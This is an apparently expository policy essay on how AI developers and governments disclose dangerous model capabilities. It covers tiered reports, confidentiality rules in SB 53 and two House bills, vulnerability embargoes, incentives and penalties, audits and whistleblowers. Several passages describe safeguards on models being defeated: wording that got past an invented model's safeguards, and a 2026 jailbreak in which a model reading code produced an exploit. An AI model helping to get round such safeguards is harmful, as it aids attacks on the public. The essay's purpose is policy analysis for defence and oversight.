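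Defenders and attackers often want the same information about a dangerous capability. An expert can't check the finding without knowing which tools the model had and how testers got it to perform the task, but an attacker could use those facts as instructions. Attackers can learn that a task is worth trying even from a bare statement that a model can do it.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose that Northfield, an invented developer, discovers that its released model Larch has become much better at attacking the software that controls factory equipment. It could put this public statement on its website:

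> Tests we completed on 5 March show that Larch can attack some industrial control software more reliably than our earlier models. We know of no misuse. We have limited the programs Larch can run and told the Commerce Department. Companies that operate industrial equipment should install all current updates and ask the department for our restricted summary. We will update this statement by 5 June.

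The restricted summary would go to equipment operators, the makers of the software and other AI developers:

> Larch completed 21 of 50 test attacks, compared with 10 for its predecessor. The improvement appears only when Larch can run programs and keep notes between sessions. Most successes involved equipment that accepts remote maintenance. Operators should turn off remote maintenance where they don't need it and require a second login check elsewhere. Developers should repeat their own tests with note-keeping switched on. Larch's safeguards stopped most, but not all, requests for this kind of help.

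A few cleared specialists would also see the technical file:

> Annex A lists the 50 tasks and the computing power Larch had for each. Annex B contains complete logs of the 21 successes. Annex C gives the wording that defeated Larch's safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts. Annex D describes two software flaws that Larch found and the makers have not yet fixed. Reviewers may read annexes B, C and D only at the department's secure site, on a computer with no network connection.

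A factory manager can act on the restricted summary without seeing any prompts. Only the technical file would let a reader repeat the attacks, but the summary would still interest an attacker because it mentions remote maintenance and note-keeping. Thousands of factories might need the summary, so Northfield should expect it to leak and leave out anything that would make a leak disastrous.

Northfield would draft all three versions because it knows the evidence best, but the authority should be able to move information between them. Otherwise, Northfield might use the technical file to hide that its safeguards failed, even though that fact alone wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

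The more people who read a secret document, the sooner it is likely to leak. If each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>readers × months</sup>.

| Readers | Over 3 months | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 30% |
| 500 | 78% | Almost 100% |

The monthly risk is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one hacker could steal the document from an office where many people read it. But a secret that has to be kept for years clearly must be limited to far fewer readers than one that only has to be kept until a software update.

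### What the laws and bills protect

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt | Independent assessments are exempt, but that exemption omits incident reports | Everything a developer submits is exempt |
| Access within government | Need-to-know limit for reports on internal use | Need-to-know limit for incident reports and risk summaries | Commerce Department would write the procedures |
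| Redactions in published documents | Allowed with a stated reason; the developer keeps the original text for five years | The same, but the department also gets an unredacted copy | No rule, since developers publish nothing under the bill |
| Anonymous statistics | Yearly from January 2027, for the legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2028, for Congress and the president | None |

Public-records laws, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), let anyone ask for government documents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a FOIA exemption that covers only material the department receives under the bill's section on independent assessments. Developers would file incident reports under a different section, so unless another provision protects those reports, the department would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the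 one for trade secrets.

State attorneys general could also receive copies under the FRONTIER Act, and a FOIA exemption doesn't stop someone from requesting a document under a state's own records law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar disclosure under state and local law as well.

Reports under that bill need strong protection because they would contain the most sensitive information, including the method of attack and any failure of safeguards. If the Commerce Department shared a report, the receiving agency would have to protect it in the same way. But this rule covers only agencies, and the department would also have to inform ten congressional leaders about some reports. The bill doesn't specify how much to tell them, though the restricted summary would usually be enough.

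SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident, so California will have fewer hazardous details to protect. However, the law's need-to-know limit applies only to reports on a developer's internal use of its models, and a report on a released model could be just as sensitive. California may also forward reports to the federal government, where the state's exemption from records requests does not apply.

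The redaction rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. Both require a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The FRONTIER Act is better here because an official receives the full text and can check whether the reason is true. For independent assessments of the largest developers, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Outside researchers and journalists could not bring such a challenge.

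### Embargoes on software flaws

Security researchers have long had to warn people about flaws without helping attackers. Their usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and tells the software maker privately. If the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
2. The researcher and the maker agree on an embargo, a period during which neither publishes the details.
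3. The maker writes and tests a fix, sometimes with other companies that have accepted the same embargo.
4. The maker releases the fix and announces the flaw, so that users know why they should install it. The researcher publishes the details then or soon afterwards.
5. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a maker releases a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires. Like Northfield's public statement, this reveals that a problem exists without explaining it.

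The deadline matters because a maker that could keep a flaw secret forever would have less reason to fix it. Secrets also seldom last. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several large companies released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them worked out the flaw, and the details were public within two weeks, but by then operators had a fix to install.

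A developer may have no equivalent fix for a dangerous capability. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, a rival may soon release a model with the same skill, and a vaccine can take years to develop. An ordinary embargo works well when the problem is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, because the developer can block the prompt.

Publishing everything after 90 days would be reckless for some capabilities, but permanent secrecy would remove the pressure to prepare. A law could require the authority to review each restriction every 90 days. The authority would consider whether defenders still needed time and whether others had already discovered the same capability, and it would have to record its reasons for any extension.

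### Official delays

Breach laws allow delays mainly to protect police investigations. SB 1386 let a company postpone its notices if the police determined that sending them would impede a criminal investigation, but set no maximum delay. The HIPAA health privacy rules are stricter. A written request from an official must specify how long the delay should last, and an oral request expires after 30 days unless the official puts it in writing.

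The US securities rule lets the Attorney General postpone a company's disclosure for 30 days if making the information public would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend this by another 30 days, and by a further 60 in extraordinary national security cases. After those 120 days, the company needs an SEC order to delay any longer.

Some data breach rules postpone the notice itself, because even a vague notice could alert the thief. A vague notice of a dangerous capability usually does less harm, so an AI law can require a prompt warning while keeping the details confidential.

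Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer reports an exploited flaw to a national cybersecurity team, which normally passes the report to teams in other affected countries. In exceptional circumstances, the team can withhold the report for as long as strictly necessary, but it must explain why to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and indicate when it will share the report.

In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the attack. It can recommend sharing the report more widely if it sees a danger to the whole system. The manufacturer may delay publishing details of a flaw it has fixed until users have had a chance to install the update. An AI law could usefully copy the requirement to give another agency a reason for secrecy and an expected end date.

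### The cryptography warnings of 2026

In late November and early December 2026, AI companies and governments had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. Many people confused two separate sets of findings.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports finding them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
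| What they affect | The mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers | Some cryptography now in use, which officials have not named |
| What the public can read | Research papers | Warnings and advice, without the methods or exact discovery dates |
| Official assessment | NIST remains confident in the new standards | British officials call the discovery new and valid, but see no immediate threat |

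Before Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, it showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The papers describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far more capable than any that exists. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

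On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies didn't make clear whether they meant Anthropic's papers. *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026) reported that the government had called the threat "significant". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

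The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The same day, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results, and urged organisations to switch to them faster.

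The companies identified themselves on 5 December as Anthropic and OpenAI. In a joint statement, they said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government and had consulted it on what to disclose (Anthropic, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), the Financial Times had reported their role two days earlier. The companies did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses.

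Withholding the methods was sensible because organisations can replace old cryptography without knowing how to attack it, and the replacement already exists. Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to defend, because organisations need those names to decide which systems to upgrade first.

Specialists began guessing at the weakness within hours. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods but suggested a larger version of RSA, a widely used algorithm, as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from this that the weakness was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, another common method. Officials have not confirmed this, and the guidance doesn't describe those algorithms as broken. If the inference is right, the warning gave skilled attackers a strong hint while leaving most organisations unsure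 what to fix.

Others read the warnings differently. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, records that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can knock important systems offline. The lack of detail left room for what Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called "increasingly dire speculation". A restricted summary naming the algorithms could have helped banks and software makers plan, but with so many readers the names would probably have leaked.

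A standard 90-day embargo would be too short here. If it started with the NSA's warning, it would end on 2 March 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems by the middle of that year, and Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems elsewhere is the end of 2030. But waiting is also risky, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack.

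Disclosure may also lead to government control. The Jerusalem Post reported in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users could do. On 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause code-breaking research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

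### Protecting the reports themselves

Attackers have broken into collections of security reports. In 2015 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, disclosed that an attacker had used a stolen password to read restricted reports in its bug-tracking system. Fifty-three of them described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43, but it believed the attacker had used one of the other ten against Firefox users.

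Government offices are vulnerable too. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments from American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data but could not rule out that they had seen some of it.

One precaution is to leave the technical file with the developer and have officials read it there. The developer could then alter the file after an accident, but the authority could detect the change if it already held a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the contents of a long file. Anthropic published hashes for some of the flaws its Mythos model found in 2026, so that it could later prove what it had known. But a hash can't show that the original file was complete, and a developer might lose or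 destroy the file, so the authority may need its own offline copies of the most important files.

Officials might also use the reports to carry out attacks. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. It also restricts publishing flaws before they are fixed and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how these reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that sponsors hacking. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. This evidence is circumstantial, because it doesn't connect particular reports to particular attacks, but it gives companies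 good reason to distrust such a system.

Democratic governments face similar suspicion. In 2023 about fifty security experts warned that the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline would give many government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which they might use for spying. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws its agencies discover or keep them for intelligence work, and Soghoian argues that this process is biased towards secrecy.

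The AI Incident Reporting Act limits how governments may use a report against the developer that filed it, but it doesn't stop an intelligence agency from using a reported hacking method against someone else. A drafter could forbid that use. Officials might resist giving up valuable hacking methods, but without the ban, developers outside the United States would have little reason to share details with the U.S. government.

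### Whether secrecy shields developers

Confidentiality meant to protect the public from attack can just as easily protect a company from embarrassment. A developer could label a failed safeguard a cybersecurity secret, and outsiders could not tell whether the label was justified. Companies already omit the cause of the attack from most American breach notices, even though those notices contain little that could help a criminal.

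Anonymous statistics don't solve this problem. If a yearly summary lists four serious incidents without naming the developers, customers can't tell whether one company had all four. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a summary without names might reveal which one was involved, so officials may leave out even more details.

Secrecy also keeps independent experts from checking whether the developer and the government have judged a danger correctly. In the cryptography case, as Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He argues that the government would be more believable if it briefed cryptographers and let them talk.

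American chemical law offers a useful compromise. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company can keep its manufacturing process secret, but generally not the results of health and safety studies. But companies often withheld the chemical's name when they reported a substantial risk, which made the published report nearly useless. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally reject claims that a name was confidential if the chemical was already on its public list.

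An AI law could similarly make developers publish their name, the model, the general kind of danger, and the dates they discovered and reported it. These facts would not normally help an attacker, and the dates would show whether a developer had reported on time. The authority could postpone publication in an emergency, such as when police were tracing stolen model weights, but only until a fixed date. The exemption from records requests would then cover the hazardous details and genuine trade secrets. A small panel of outside experts with security clearance could check redactions and publish how often it overruled a developer or the authority.

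## Making developers look and report

A developer that never looks for dangerous capabilities will have none to report. Under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers a problem or has grounds to believe there is one, so a company that tests its models thoroughly takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. Other developers may know about dangerous capabilities and not report them. Heavier penalties can deter that, but they don't give developers a reason to test their models.

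### The advantage of not knowing

American law on lead paint has the same weakness. People who sell or rent out most homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about, but they don't have to test for it. An owner who has never tested can truthfully write that they know of none, but if they test and find lead, they have to tell every later buyer. The law partly makes up for this by giving buyers ten days to arrange their own inspection. Outsiders can't inspect a frontier model in the same way, because they rarely get to use it without its safeguards.

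Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and has a one in four chance of revealing a dangerous capability, which would cost $36 million to report. Running the test adds $11 million to the developer's expected costs (2 + 0.25 × 36). Skipping it costs nothing and creates no duty to report.

Developers have other reasons to test. They may be liable if a model causes harm, their customers ask for results, and many of their staff worry about the risks. The largest companies already run many such tests. A reporting duty is more likely to discourage optional ones, such as retesting a model that is already on sale.

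An AI law could counter this by adopting HIPAA's standard, which treats an organisation as knowing what it would have known with reasonable diligence. But a court could apply that standard only if experts broadly agreed on which tests a diligent developer runs.

### When reporting pays

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modelled a company's choice between reporting a security breach and hiding it. The breach itself costs the company the same either way, so only the other costs affect the choice:

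1. If the company reports, it pays a disclosure cost *D*, which includes paperwork and damage to its reputation.
2. If it stays silent, the authority audits it with probability *a*. The model assumes that an audit always finds the breach.
3. A company caught this way pays the disclosure cost and also a penalty *S*.

Silence therefore costs *a* × (*D* + *S*) on average, and reporting is at least as cheap when

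*a* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *S*)

If the disclosure cost is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, the authority has to audit at least 17 percent of silent companies. Cutting the penalty to 0.1 raises that minimum to 67 percent.

The model also covers companies that don't know about their own breaches. Laube and Böhme assume in their examples that a company's detection systems miss one breach in five. An auditor can't tell whether a silent company hid a breach or never noticed it, so both pay the penalty. This is hard on honest companies, but it removes the advantage of not knowing. At an audit rate of one in six, a company that missed its breach pays an average of 0.2, the same as reporting would have cost.

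The AI laws and bills penalise a developer for failing to report an incident only if it knew about the incident or had grounds to know. That is fairer than penalising every failure to report, but a developer that didn't look faces no penalty, so developers again benefit from not knowing. Legislators could avoid both punishing honest companies and rewarding careless ones by requiring the tests themselves.

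In the model, a reporting duty often does more harm than good, even with audits and penalties. It reduces total costs when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting is cheap, companies detect most breaches and the authority gives useful advice. Frontier AI fits the first condition fairly well, since a trick that defeats one AI model's safeguards often works on others, but reporting dangerous capabilities is not cheap.

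A companion model suggests the opposite about testing. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that companies under a reporting duty may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Both results are theoretical and use no data on real companies.

### Evidence that companies hide breaches

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looked for concealment in 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on American stock markets between 2010 and 2015. It counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it before an outsider discovered it. In another 86 cases the companies treated the attack as immaterial.

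| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share price over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

A company worth $10 billion would lose $72 million of its value in a month over a disclosed attack and $356 million over a withheld one. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, which would exaggerate the difference. But the withheld attacks were also worse by the companies' own estimates of the damage and by an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Companies seem to have disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the serious ones.

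Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors had to be before managers would disclose an attack. If losses are spread evenly, the worst attack that managers still disclose costs about twice as much as the average disclosed attack, or 1.44 percent of the share price. A withheld attack costs 3.56 percent on average. Managers therefore gain nothing by hiding an attack of that size once investors think there is a 40 percent chance of a hidden attack (1.44 ÷ 3.56), because the share price will already have fallen by as much as disclosure would lower it. The 40 percent figure is rough because it assumes that losses are spread evenly.

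Nobody knows how many attacks stayed hidden for good. Companies with weaker governance and fewer financial analysts following them were more likely to withhold news of an attack. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when they had more discretion. This gives modest support for defining precisely what triggers a duty to report.

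Uber's response to a 2016 breach shows how far a company may go to hide one. Hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A new chief executive disclosed the theft a year later, and the company paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime.

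### Penalties and the cost of reporting

We can use the same formula to check whether the proposed penalties are large enough. Suppose a developer earns $20 million a day from a model. It thinks reporting a dangerous capability would carry a 5 percent chance of an 18-day suspension, which costs $18 million on average (0.05 × 18 × 20). It also expects to lose $18 million through lawsuits and departing customers. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $36 million, as in the earlier example.

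The table compares SB 53 with two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives. It assumes that the developer hides the finding for 90 days past the deadline and then pays the maximum penalty. It also assumes that all three measures cover the finding, although only the AI Incident Reporting Act lists capabilities.

| | Maximum penalty | After 90 days | Chance of being caught that makes reporting cheaper |
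|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 97% |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million | 29% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million per violation per day | $180 million | 17% |

SB 53's penalty makes almost no difference to a company of this size. The law also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large developers. The daily penalties in the two bills are much stronger, if courts treat a missing report as a violation that continues each day.

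Daily penalties are weaker when an authority discovers the concealment quickly. If discovery took only 10 days, the AI Incident Reporting Act's penalty would be $20 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 64 percent to deter concealment. A fine based on revenue avoids this problem. The GDPR allows up to 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover for failing to notify a breach, and the EU's AI Act allows up to 3 percent for violations by developers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $7.3 billion in annual revenue, or $20 million a day, those limits are $146 million and $219 million.

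Managers might care more about personal liability than about a fine their company can afford. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order, but no criminal penalty for hiding the incident that might have led to that order. Lawmakers could make it a crime for executives to knowingly order or approve a concealment, as consumer product law already does.

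### Protecting the developer that reports

Legislators can also reduce the legal risk of reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the other bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, does so with a use restriction, which limits how a report may be used against the developer that filed it. Nobody may use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also may not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

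The bill makes three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety.
- The Commerce Department may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone may still hold the developer liable for what happened if they can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose a model hacks a hospital and the developer reports it. The hospital can't use the report in court, but it can ask for the developer's logs, which predate the report. Government investigators have a harder problem, because if they knew to ask for the logs only from reading the report, the developer could argue that they didn't obtain the logs independently.

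The ban on using reports to regulate also conflicts with the first exception. An order to withdraw a dangerous model is both regulation and an attempt to prevent a risk. The exception probably takes priority, since under the bill the use restriction may not limit such action. It is less clear whether the department could use twenty reports of the same failed safeguard to write a rule for the whole industry, because the rule would also bind the companies that had reported. The bill should expressly allow the department to use reports to write general rules.

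In the invented example, a use restriction could at best spare a developer that reported its finding the $18 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It wouldn't protect against a suspension, so reporting would still cost $18 million. A developer that hid the finding would have no report to protect, so if caught it would lose the full $36 million and pay the penalty. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, reporting would therefore be cheaper once the chance of being caught reached about 8 percent, or 18 ÷ (36 + 180), instead of 17 percent. With SB 53's penalty, the figure would be 49 percent, or 18 ÷ (36 + 1), instead of 97 percent.

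There is some evidence that lawsuits discourage disclosure. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of their own research, Amir, Levi and Livne suggest that companies justify their silence by calling attacks immaterial, but probably stay silent for fear of being sued. But they also found that companies in high-tech industries, where the risk of lawsuits is greater, were more likely to disclose. A company that expects investors to sue over a cover-up has a reason to be open. A use restriction should therefore protect prompt reports without shielding anyone from a lawsuit over concealment.

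### Aviation's near-miss reports

Supporters of use restrictions often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

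The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names before sharing what they learn.

| | NASA's aviation reports | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individual pilots, controllers and other staff | The company |
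| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Recipient | An agency that can't punish anyone | The department that enforces the law |
| Protection | The FAA can't use the report in enforcement, and it waives some penalties if the person reports within 10 days | Nobody can use the report against the developer, with three exceptions |
| Excluded | Accidents and crimes; deliberate violations get no waiver | Nothing, however careless the developer was |

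The main objection to the bill's use restriction is that it protects negligent developers. A developer could ignore several internal warnings, release a model that helps someone attack a water utility, and then file a complete report. Neither the state nor the victims could use that report, and the developer might hold all the other evidence. A pilot who reports crashing a plane gets no such protection. The FAA's rule mostly protects an employee who made an honest mistake, whereas the bill protects a company that may have profited from taking the risk.

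Supporters can reply that without protection, developers might not report at all, so victims would have no report to use. This argument is good for near misses and test results, which outsiders would seldom discover. It is weaker once someone has been hurt, because victims, police and journalists will look for the cause.

The law could fully protect reports of capabilities and near misses, and give limited protection to reports of incidents that caused serious harm. For those incidents, it could keep the developer's analysis out of court but not the underlying facts. American law already treats accident investigations in a similar way. In a suit for damages, a court can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident, but it can admit the factual findings of the Board's investigators. Deliberate or reckless conduct should get no protection.

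### The June 2026 export controls

Developers may fear a government order more than a lawsuit, and the example they most likely have in mind is the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the version for general use, had extra safeguards to stop people from using its hacking ability.

The US government already knew a good deal about the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and officials hadn't objected.

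On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify a recall.

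The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

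According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that in one case the model also produced an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's report had prompted the order.

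The government published no explanation of its own. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the letter relied on powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. Four House members from both parties asked what analysis officials had done beforehand. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models, and had recently considered export controls over a South Korean company's access to Mythos. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the jailbreak mattered.

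On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter to block the technique. Anthropic (2026) maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no hacking skill unique to Mythos. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government on testing and sharing information.

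The episode shows that being open gives a developer little protection. Anthropic had shared its models with the government before the launch and still lost them three days after it. Keeping quiet wouldn't have prevented this, because Amazon found the jailbreak without Anthropic's help. The episode doesn't show that developers get punished for being open, since the order did not follow a report by Anthropic about its own model. Outside researchers may conclude that a report to the government can shut down a product they and their customers rely on, and so may prefer to tell only the developer.

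Developers would have less to fear if the government had to follow a known procedure. The AI developer Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The FRONTIER Act would partly provide such a process. The Commerce Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing even a provisional order. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. The government would also have to give written reasons for a final order.

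The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the June order relied on the danger that foreign militaries or spies might obtain the technology. Officials could argue that this is a different reason and use export controls again. If Congress wants to prevent that, it should apply the same procedure to any order that withdraws a model because of its capabilities.

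The AI Incident Reporting Act wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because its use restriction protects information that a developer submits, and this information came from Amazon. Even if Anthropic had reported the jailbreak, the Act's exception for preventing risks would probably have allowed the order.

### Compulsory tests

If every developer must run certain tests, none can avoid a duty to report by staying ignorant. A law could name the areas to test, such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. It could require tests before release, at fixed intervals afterwards and whenever a model gains an important new tool. Testers should have to try hard to bring out dangerous capabilities, with safeguards off and with the tools an attacker would use.

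Neither SB 53 nor the AI Incident Reporting Act sets such a minimum. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promises fewer tests is required to run fewer. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could include particular tests, but only for large developers.

The penalty for skipping a test has to exceed what the developer saves. In the earlier example the developer saved $11 million, so if inspectors noticed half of all skipped tests, the penalty would have to be more than $22 million. A developer could also run the test badly on purpose, so it should have to keep complete logs, and officials should repeat a sample of the tests.

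### Audits

An auditor with access to a developer's records could find results the company had not reported. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't soften them first.

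The bill bars a developer from tying its annual auditor's pay to the results of the audit, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can bias the results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

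Auditing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and few organisations are qualified to do it, so assigning auditors at random might not always be practical. But the Commerce Department could pay auditors from a fee on developers, choose them from a licensed list and have a second team repeat part of the work.

The FRONTIER Act has another gap. A verification organisation can refer violations of the bill's section on verification to prosecutors, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An organisation that discovered a hidden incident could describe it in its next assessment, which might be months away. The bill should require the organisation to tell the Under Secretary within a few days.

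### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a hidden result long before an auditor does. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

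These protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who found a worrying result while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations. Since SB 53 doesn't require developers to report dangerous capabilities, concealing one may not be a violation.

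Neither federal bill protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but nothing in it would stop the company from firing that employee if it found out. An earlier draft of the legislation contained whistleblower protections, and Congress could restore them. The protections should also cover contractors and former staff, and apply to any honest report of a capability or incident, whether or not the developer had broken a law.

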